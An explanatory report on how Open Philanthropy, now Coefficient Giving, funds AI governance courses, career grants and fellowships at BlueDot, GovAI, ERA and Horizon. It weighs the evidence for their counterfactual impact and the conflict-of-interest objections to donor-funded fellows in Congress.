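# Open Philanthropy's support for training and careers in AI governance

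## The funder and the courses, grants and fellowships it pays for

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutional decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Many who work in the field came to it from other careers. A newcomer can now take a free course, live on a grant while changing jobs, and then spend three months at a research centre on a fellowship. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement, usually with a supervisor. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, pays for much of this.

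Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Open Philanthropy has made AI grants since 2015, mainly because of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of global harm.

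The grantmaker's spending on AI has grown quickly. Its published AI safety grants for 2025 came to roughly $400 million, and in spring 2026 it expected to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work over the year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a further projected $40 billion a year for AI safety depends on two stock-market listings. Training and career support take a small share of present spending, but the organisations that provide them are small, so the funder's share of their income can be large.

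### Two budgets

More than one part of Open Philanthropy funds training. Grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, fall under "potential risks from advanced AI". Grants to individuals and to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses, fall under capacity building. This is the funder's term for spending meant to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem, which others call field-building.

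Under Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the capacity-building team funds projects that bring new people into the work, support those already in it, or add to public discussion. "Transformative" means causing change at least as large as that of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. The document lists BlueDot's courses on technical AI safety and AI governance as an example of past support. The team does not mainly fund research or policy work itself, and it asks applicants whose proposals would also suit the separate AI governance programme to apply there.

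In practice the two budgets overlap. According to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, GovAI planned to spend the grant on research and on developing "a talent pipeline" for people entering the field, but the money came from the AI risk budget. Counting only capacity-building grants therefore leaves out some of the funder's spending on training, but including all of GovAI's grants would overstate it because general support also pays for research.

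### The BlueDot course

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and its governance course has changed a good deal since. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, BlueDot now has 20 staff, has trained more than 10,000 people, and has been headquartered in San Francisco since 2026.

The 2024 version lasted twelve weeks. According to *AI Governance Course*, published by AI Safety Fundamentals (BlueDot's name for its courses at the time), participants spent two to three hours a week on reading and exercises for the first eight weeks. They also joined a weekly two-hour video discussion with about five others and a facilitator. They then spent four weeks on a project of their choice, with a weekly feedback session. Experts at Cambridge and GovAI had helped to design the curriculum. BlueDot estimated the cost at roughly £600 per participant. The course was free,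 but participants could pay what they liked at the end. The eight units in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* covered, in order, how AI systems work, their possible benefits and harms, the tools of AI policy, existing rules, company practice, proposals for new rules, and ways to contribute.

BlueDot Impact's current course, *Frontier AI Governance*, is free and takes around 40 hours. Participants cover its six units either over six consecutive days or part-time over six weeks. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour live discussion led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. The course takes roughly as many hours as the old eight-week reading phase, but no longer includes the four-week project.

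BlueDot Impact requires no technical degree or earlier course, but places are limited. In a blog post for applicants, it said that it rejected about 75% of them and that discussion groups had seven to nine people. It looked for people who had already begun to engage with the subject and had a definite plan for after the course. BlueDot then also treated its AGI Strategy course as a prerequisite, but it has since dropped that rule.

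The unit titles below follow BlueDot Impact's outline of *Frontier AI Governance*. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* gives the fullest public list of readings. The course is an independent, in-person cohort of twelve people that uses the curriculum as BlueDot updated it in September 2026.

**1. State of Play at the Frontier.** Participants learn to read evidence about the most capable models, including system cards, in which developers report a model's abilities and risks, and tests by outside groups. One example in BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations* is the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimates how long each task would take a person, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate. Participants consider which tasks METR included and what changes if a user needs reliable rather than occasional success.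 They then write a short briefing for a decision-maker.

**2. Power, Windows, and Dependencies.** This unit covers the companies, governments and international bodies that can act. It opens with a 2026 security breach involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an article that calls it "unclear" whether any law required someone to report the breach. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* distinguishes legal authority from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it. The exercise is to map the actors.

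**3. The Proposal Landscape.** Participants compare strategies such as international agreements, control of computing power, and private auditing. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* compares two plans: governments halt frontier development under Plan S, while Plan A lets it continue subject to safety conditions that others can verify. A single team wrote both scenarios and recommends Plan A, so BlueDot adds a treaty summary from MIRI, a research institute that argues for a halt. For each plan, participants trace the steps from intervention to good outcome and identify the hardest dependency and the worst possible failure. They may reject both plans if they can explain why a premise the plans share is wrong. In another exercise, they argue for a view they oppose.

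**4. Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit.** Here participants suppose that AI has begun to speed up AI research faster than institutions can follow. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* assigns competing accounts of how far this speed-up could go and where people and computing power would still limit it. One reading predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI. In another, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the power knowledge gives its holders is a deeper danger than losing control of machines. For BlueDot Impact's *Exercise*, participants find the first point at which their favoured proposal fails, redesign it, and write one page on the trade-offs of the new design.

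**5. Contested Questions in AI Governance.** Each group debates one of two BlueDot Impact topics. *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* concerns models whose trained parameters anyone can download. *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* includes a draft treaty, Nora Belrose's case that a pause would backfire, and a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier laboratories who want tools for pacing development. Participants write roughly a page on their own position and where they are least sure of it. BlueDot has three more debates in draft, including one on how much direct control governments should have over advanced AI.

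**6. Finding Your Leverage Point.** In the last unit, BlueDot Impact asks participants to write down what they now believe, what needs doing, and what skills, contacts and savings they bring. They also decide how they would spend a $1 million grant. They commit to one action within 30 days and a six-month plan, which the group then checks for flaws. The unit also points to fellowships, including those at GovAI and at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people in US government offices.

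This course spends far less time on the basics than the 2024 version did, and far more on what to do if AI advances very fast. It also leads more directly to the next stage, since BlueDot points participants to its own grants, which did not exist when the 2024 version ran.

### Grants to individuals

A person who wants to leave a job and retrain can apply to the funder or to BlueDot. The main difference is over degrees.

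Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and periods of exploration, at any career stage and in any country. Its hypothetical applicants include a future law student who wants to work in government and a machine-learning professor on sabbatical. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received one grant in early 2020 for a year of research on AI governance and another in late 2021 towards a doctorate at Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* pay people to work full-time for a defined period on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot will generally not fund a master's degree or a doctorate, because it thinks a degree is not the most direct route for most people.

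BlueDot publishes more about the size of its awards than the funder does. Its career grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it has given $5.3 million across 84 grants, a mean of about $63,000. Anyone who needs less can apply for one of its Rapid Grants. The funder publishes no range. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, last updated in June 2025, gives a total of $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025 but not the number of recipients, so the mean can't be calculated. BlueDot started making grants only in 2026, and in less than a year its career grants have reached about 70% of that total.

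Applying to either is quick. The funder asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. It aims to decide within six weeks and sometimes interviews applicants briefly by video. BlueDot estimates that its form takes 45 minutes and a decision takes about two weeks. It asks for work samples, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could eventually reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot interviews selected applicants and may contact a referee.

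Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. Recipients must report other income and any change in their enrolment, and the funder may then adjust the grant. BlueDot Impact's test is looser. It will fund a career move that could happen without the grant, provided the money would change the move's timing, focus, ambition or likelihood. But it supervises recipients much more closely, with weekly written updates, regular check-ins and a final report. BlueDot's recipients cannot hold a job alongside the grant, and those who find a full-time role return any unspent money. BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

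In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications to its own programme jointly with BlueDot. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision on every grant, but BlueDot, which depends on it for a large part of its income, was helping to assess who else should receive the funder's money. Some of those applicants will have taken BlueDot's courses.

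### Fellowships at GovAI and ERA

GovAI's fellowships last three months and are normally full-time and in person. Fellows carry out a research project under expert guidance. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a group from varied professions and disciplines, some of whom took up subjects entirely new to them.

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* ran in London from 8 June to 28 August. It paid £12,000 and provided travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. GovAI set no strict degree requirement. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* had the same dates and pay, and was for people who want to work in AI governance outside research.

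The Washington version pays more but is open only to applicants who already have the right to work in the United States, as GovAI does not sponsor visas for them. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* both offer a stipend of $21,000, and the winter fellowship runs from 18 January to 9 April. Fundit's listing, *DC Summer Fellowship*, gives 7 June 2027 as the start of the next summer round and describes the programme as bipartisan and open to both early-career and more experienced applicants.

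ERA, formerly the Existential Risk Alliance, runs a similar programme in Cambridge, England. Its fellows spend ten weeks researching AI safety or governance with a mentor. *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027* (Saeed, 2026) lists a stipend of £10,000 for the coming winter round, or £1,000 a week, the same rate GovAI paid in London.

A place on the 2024 course cost about £600. A London fellow's stipend is £12,000, not including supervision and office space, and the average BlueDot career grant is around $63,000. The funder can therefore put many people through a course for what it costs to move one person into the field full-time.

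### What the funder has granted

Adding up the grants takes some care, because the funder has revised several of them and many have near-identical titles.

GovAI's total is the easiest to get wrong. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to GovAI has ten entries up to February 2025. Two entries from November 2024, for $400,000 and $600,000, are both titled "General Support", and both count toward the total. The February 2025 entry of $2,995,207 is already the sum of two grants, as the copy of the funder's notice in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* shows. A separate field-building grant of $441,613 dates from the same month. The list ends before the June 2025 grant and another in May 2025, and the total below leaves out the May grant.

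The table's earliest sum for BlueDot comes from Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, which is another copy of a funder's notice. The next comes from Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, and the funder changed that amount in February 2025. Good Ventures also recorded the far larger grant that followed, which covers three years.

Open Philanthropy reported its April 2024 grant to ERA as £809,000, or approximately $832,814. That implies about $1.03 to the pound, while its figures for the 2023 and 2025 ERA grants both imply about $1.25. Either one of the 2024 figures is wrong, or Open Philanthropy revised one and not the other.

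| Recipient | Date | Sum | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | June 2023 | £300,000 (about $388,890) | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot | July 2023 | £1,220,321 (about $1,542,364) | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot | August 2024 | $2,468,511 over two years | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot | 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
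| GovAI | 2020 to February 2025 | $12,994,152 in ten entries | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | AI risk | Good Ventures |
| ERA | January 2023 | £661,720 (about $822,620) | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | April 2024 | £809,000 (dollar figure inconsistent) | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | 2025 | £1,876,458 (about $2,344,072) | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
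| Individuals | 2022 to 2025 | $7,486,651 | Capacity building | Good Ventures |

The four BlueDot grants in the table total about $30 million, not counting an earlier one in June 2022. BlueDot Impact reports having raised $71 million but doesn't name the donors. Its timeline shows $5 million raised in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, which leaves about $41 million for all other years. Most of that probably arrived in 2026, because the funder's two grants in 2023 came to less than $2 million and BlueDot was then a much smaller organisation. It could be a further grant from Coefficient Giving, money from other donors, or both. According to published records, the funder has supplied at least two-fifths of the $71 million, and its share may be much higher.

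## The case for paying people to enter AI governance

People who support this spending usually reason in four steps:

1. Too few skilled people work on the risks of advanced AI.
2. Courses, grants and fellowships bring in people who would not have come, or bring them in sooner.
3. Those people go on to do valuable work.
4. A dollar or a year spent on recruitment can therefore achieve more than one spent on the work itself.

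Supporters call the last step the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal (2026) gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone can spend a little time working on AI safety, or use the same time to persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the persuader has almost doubled their lifetime contribution. With 40-year careers and one year spent on persuasion, they contribute 79 years of work between them instead of 40.

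That sum depends heavily on what the friend would have done otherwise. If the friend would have joined six months later anyway, a year of persuasion adds only half a year of work, less than the time spent. An organiser who spends a year on a course and brings 100 people in six months early adds 50 years of work. A full account would also subtract the value of whatever the recruits gave up. What matters is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

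Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. When she joined the funder in 2021, she split her time between this work and grants for technical research. She later dropped the research grants because she thought capacity building did several times more good, perhaps ten times. She now believes that many of the latest hires at organisations such as GovAI and RAND would achieve more by founding or helping to start capacity-building organisations, though she says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

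### Who the field lacks

Open Philanthropy set out its early reasoning at the end of 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It judged that few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, which it found understandable because the subject is speculative and lies beyond most organisations' planning horizons. It made field-building one of its four priorities, alongside research, advocacy for goals it had come to favour, and advice to governments and companies.

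Open Philanthropy was also unsure which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. In the post's example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers that to 20. This uncertainty gives a funder a reason to pay for people who can work out which policies are good, though those people may also get the answer wrong.

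By 2023 the funder could describe more precisely the people the field lacked. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), based on conversations with experts in the field, lists twelve kinds of applicant the funder wanted for its career grants. They include a chip engineer interested in hardware controls, a security specialist who could protect AI systems from theft, a lawyer who knows antitrust or liability law, an expert on international treaties, and a Washington policy professional, ideally with experience of winning support from both parties. All but one already have a profession; the exception is someone with the skills to become a journalist.

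### What people in the field credit

Open Philanthropy twice surveyed people about how they had come to work on catastrophic risks. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, which 217 people answered in late 2020. Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, well before most people could match one of Hazell's profiles.

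Each respondent chose up to four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy counted 867 answers. About 38% named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing, or group or forum connected with the movement. The other 62% were harder to classify and ranged from medical school to a supportive family.

The funder had thought that a few efforts might have over 100 times the effect of the rest. Respondents also rated 34 named influences, and the best scored about 40 times as much as the worst. None received more than 10% of the points. That gives a funder some reason to support many programmes instead of searching for a single best one. But Rose acknowledges that the survey is mostly "data about success stories". It contains little about people who started on this path and left, or who might have started and didn't. Respondents also knew that a major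 funder of the field could see their names.

Bergal reports that the second survey, from 2023, had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. As in the first survey, respondents listed their four main influences without prompting, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25% of respondents, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

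The 60% is less impressive because each person had four chances to name a funded programme. If each answer had a one-in-five chance of being one, about 59% of people would name at least one. So funded programmes could have received only about a fifth of the credit.

The survey evidence also has little to do with governance training. Five people named the online course that became part of BlueDot's programme, and Bergal's list of influences includes neither GovAI nor ERA. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, before these programmes reached their present size. Bergal adds that her team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people may have thought of funded programmes because the funder was asking.

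### BlueDot's count of its 2022 students

BlueDot has tried to estimate how many people one of its courses brought into AI safety. In 2022 it ran a technical course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. It judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In 2024 it searched for the participants online and surveyed them, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time.

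BlueDot used the additional 105 people's course applications to estimate how many had entered because of the course. Eighty-five had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot attributes their entry to the course.

| Participants in 2024 | Number | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already worked on AI safety before the course | 18 | 5% |
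| Entered afterwards, having planned to | 85 | 25% |
| Entered afterwards, with no earlier plan to | 20 | 6% |
| Not found to be working on AI safety | 219 | 64% |

BlueDot gives the total share working on AI safety as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. The share it attributes to the course is about 6%. That may be too high, since BlueDot in one place says only that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in the field. It could also be too low, because some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans. BlueDot says the course helped those 85 find suitable roles sooner, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

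The course still looks cheap using the smaller number. At £440 each, 342 places cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each person in the group of 20, which is less than the £12,000 stipend for one GovAI fellow in London.

BlueDot's figure of 20 is weak because it assessed its own course without a comparison group, so it had to judge what each person would have done without the course. Public interest in AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, and some people with no plans to enter the field would have changed their minds anyway. BlueDot could have checked how many of the 108 rejected applicants had entered the field by 2024. The result is also a poor guide to its present courses, because BlueDot accepted about three-quarters of applicants in 2022 but has since reported accepting only about a quarter for its governance course.

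### Evidence from governance programmes

BlueDot Impact has published no equivalent study of its governance course. It introduced a new version in 2023, and its report on that year contains testimonials but no figures for where participants went to work. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that BlueDot doesn't define such a role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method.

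GovAI has better figures. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the rest are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields. GovAI has also built its first full database of alumni careers, which would make a proper study much easier.

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows (74 according to its director's introduction), fewer than one applicant in 200. People selected from so large a pool would probably have had good prospects without the fellowship. About a fifth of GovAI's alumni have done another fellowship in the field, so two programmes can each count the same person as a success.

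According to Coefficient Giving, the first of two grants to Cecil Abungu, the constitutional lawyer, paid for six months at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and six months with a research group at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He read widely, attended and presented at seminars, and met leading researchers. The second grant supported his doctorate and left him time for ILINA, a programme that trains Africans for AI governance work and that Coefficient Giving also funds. Without that grant, Abungu said, he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree.

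The second grant seems to have given him time that a doctoral student with a second job would have lacked. It may not have changed his career, since he was already in the field. Bryce Cai, who received a grant to move into technical AI safety, thinks he would have been delayed by several months without it.

The funder presumably chose to feature these four recipients because things went well for them. An estimate of the average effect would also have to include recipients who went back to their old jobs and those who would have moved into AI governance without a grant, by living on their savings. The funder could publish the same four stories whether one grant in four changed a career or one in forty.

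### Would they have come anyway?

Some of the programmes' supporters think they would have entered the field without help. Hazell received a career grant from Open Philanthropy, took a GovAI fellowship and then joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team. Hazell wrote in a statement for Bergal's post that the grant and fellowship were both very important, but that Hazell would "probably" have found a way into AI governance without them. They made Hazell useful much faster. Of the nine longer career histories in the post, only Catherine Brewer's is mainly about AI governance. Brewer also went from a GovAI fellowship to a job at Open Philanthropy, and credits friends at Oxford with making the change happen about six months sooner.

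Supporters reply that getting people into the field sooner is worth paying for. A year gained is 2.5% of a 40-year career, but if the most important decisions about AI fall within five years, it is 20% of the useful time. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, makes this argument in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit. He says MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field quickly, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. This defence is reasonable, but it substantially changes the multiplier argument, because the programme can be credited only with the months it saved each recruit rather than a whole career.

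Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, ERA and the Horizon fellowship but not GovAI. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on asking participants. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such committed people may well have entered the field by another route. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, argued similarly in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them.

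Thomas-Walters suggested comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. A commenter who has selected participants for such programmes objected that the programmes exist mainly for the best three people in a group of about 15, who are far from the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Both may be right. A comparison near the cut-off would help a funder decide whether to pay for extra places, but it would be less help in deciding whether the programme should exist.

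Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS but hasn't published them. The funder may therefore know more than outsiders, but nobody else can check its reasoning.

Recruiting someone who would otherwise have stayed out of AI governance may not increase the number of people working in the field. If the employer would have hired someone equally good, the programme has mainly changed who holds the job. Programmes can still save employers time by finding and screening candidates, but that is a smaller benefit than adding another person to the field.

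It is also unclear whether the recruits' work does good. GovAI reports that its alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, but holding these jobs doesn't show that they reduced any risk. Bergal accepts that capacity building can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential allies and give influence to people who do harm, but she thinks the benefits have been much larger. One reader of her post disagreed, arguing that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reply was that anyone who counts this harm must also count the wider movement against catastrophic risk as a benefit. Neither side offered a way to measure whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

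### Which jobs are hard to fill

The argument from scarcity is strongest where employers can't find people, and research may no longer be the best example. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a 2026 panel, describes research vacancies that attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for other jobs, such as programme manager, chief of staff and founder, often attract only a few. GovAI also reports "urgent demand" for people outside research, which is why it created its Applied Track, due to run again in summer 2027.

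Experienced people seem to be scarcer than motivated ones. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* (2026) draws on eight interviews, mostly with governance and field-building organisations. Interviewees described plenty of motivated juniors but a shortage of senior people with experience of operations, management or policy. One leader of a small research organisation had no such difficulty, having recently filled a post through a referral. Most of the organisations hired through personal connections, so some of the shortage may be due to employers not finding or recognising good outsiders.

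MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Another course for beginners can then add applicants without filling more jobs. A grant that brings in an experienced manager could let an employer hire several juniors who are already looking for work.

The evidence on governance itself is thin. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and was less certain about policy than about any other area. She found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few had left places empty despite many applications. Suitable applicants could be rare, or programmes could be turning good ones away, since even the best selection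 methods predict job performance only moderately well.

The most recent data Żurek saw, which is unpublished, suggests that employers most want experienced political operators and people who combine technical knowledge with policy skills. Hazell's 2023 list included both. It is hard to train either kind of person with a course, because much of what they know comes from working inside government. Some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and many governance jobs are in Washington or Brussels. A career grant can help a person meet some of these conditions, and a placement in a government office can give them the experience.

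## The objection to donor-funded fellows in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know AI or biotechnology, trains them, helps them find a host in Washington (in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank), and pays them for up to two years. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Critics object that a private donor with strong views on AI policy should not pay the staff who help make it.

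### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting people who understood the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship for them and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Fifteen people took placements in AI or biosecurity policy, and Zwetsloot then turned the project into a separate nonprofit.

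Ogar (2026) describes the current process in *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*. Applicants answer a few questions in up to 100 words each. They need expertise in a technology but no policy experience. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then meet in Washington for a weekend. In April and May they approach the hosts they prefer, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Nearly all find a placement, and most start in the summer.

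Horizon will pay junior fellows $78,000 and fellows $130,000, up from $70,000 and $105,000 in 2023. For 2027 it has added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and will earn $190,000 or more. They may lead areas of work and advise senior decision-makers. Adding them could ease the shortage of experienced people, but it also brings donor-paid staff closer to the decisions.

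Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors. The summary doesn't name those donors, so Good Ventures' founders may have supplied more than 39%.

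### What Politico found

Most later criticism of Horizon draws on *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's 2023 investigation for Politico. Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that deal with AI. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows' work would include "drafting legislation".

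Bordelon also concluded, more broadly, that Open Philanthropy's network was pushing Washington to focus on speculative dangers rather than present harms, possibly to the benefit of leading AI companies. He supported this mainly with critics' opinions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to have time for only one serious attempt at AI law and worried that it would focus on long-term risk.

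Bordelon does not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any legislator whose position a fellow changed. His most detailed example of lobbying is Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist who circulated a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow.

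Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides always supervised the office's fellow, and Young's said that the fellow there did little work on AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that even in the first year the funder played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

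Open Philanthropy's own documents suggest a closer relationship with the fellowship at the start. In August 2022 it wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy also called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship" when it announced the first class. This doesn't prove that anyone rejected applicants for their beliefs, but an applicant in 2022 could easily have concluded that sharing the funder's concerns would help.

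### The argument about conflicts of interest

The objection is that a donor who wants the government to adopt particular AI policies is paying people who help to write them. These fellows know where their salary comes from and may hope for a later job at an organisation with the same funder, so they may favour the donor's priorities without being asked. On this view, a fellow has a conflict of interest as soon as they start work on AI policy, even without proof that they obeyed the donor, just as a judge with shares in a company has a conflict before giving any ruling.

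Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws on subjects where their backers could gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, raised a similar objection that did not depend on a financial motive. He compared Horizon to a nominally independent foundation, funded by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, that supplied congressional offices with foreign-policy experts. He wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

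Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Some fellows have worked on subjects that have little to do with the donor's concern about AI catastrophe, including technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity, and one helped to run the federal programme of free COVID tests and masks.

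These replies are a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders. They are less convincing on the charge that donors gain influence by choosing which subjects to fund. By paying for specialists in AI and biosecurity, a donor can get Congress to spend more time on both, even if the specialists disagree with the donor about what to do. The grants would also have largely failed by the funder's own standard if Horizon's fellows had no effect on policy.

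### What the rules allow

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not appear to let nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, although Politico and the Washington Examiner both report that it covers Congress as well as the executive branch. The Act's definition of a federal agency, reproduced in USLegal's *Federal Agency Law and Legal Definition*, includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but not the House, the Senate or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the Library of Congress. Both chambers instead admit fellows under their own ethics rules.

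The Act does allow executive agencies to take on a nonprofit's employee for up to two years. Under federal regulations, the nonprofit normally first needs certification that it mainly provides services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities.

The Senate allows fellowships that are mainly for the fellow's education. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* states the funding rule in two ways. Under the narrower version, fellows may not work on issues related to their funder's interest if their funding comes primarily from a single person, company or industry. The broader version applies this restriction to any programme with an outside funder. The guidance doesn't define "interest".

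Under the narrower rule, an AI fellow from the first class looks hard to defend if a policy goal counts as an interest, because Open Philanthropy paid for that class and Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. Later classes are easier to defend because Good Ventures' recorded share is below half. Under the broader rule, much depends on whether the funder is taken to be Horizon, which says it has no policy goals, or the donors behind it, some of whom plainly have them.

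In the House, fellows should not have duties that bring any direct or indirect benefit to their sponsor. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may help a committee but not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. That example concerns money, and the manual doesn't say whether a donor benefits when Congress adopts a policy the donor favours. In a letter in the manual, the committee recalls an older and stricter general principle, a 1977 commission's conclusion that private parties should not pay for the House's official business. Fellowships are an exception because they are educational.

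Horizon's new senior tier fits that exception badly. A recent graduate in a Senate office is learning how Congress works. Someone with 12 years' experience who leads an area of work may also learn a good deal, but it is harder to argue that education is the main purpose of the placement. If Horizon places senior fellows in Congress, their hosts will have to make that argument.

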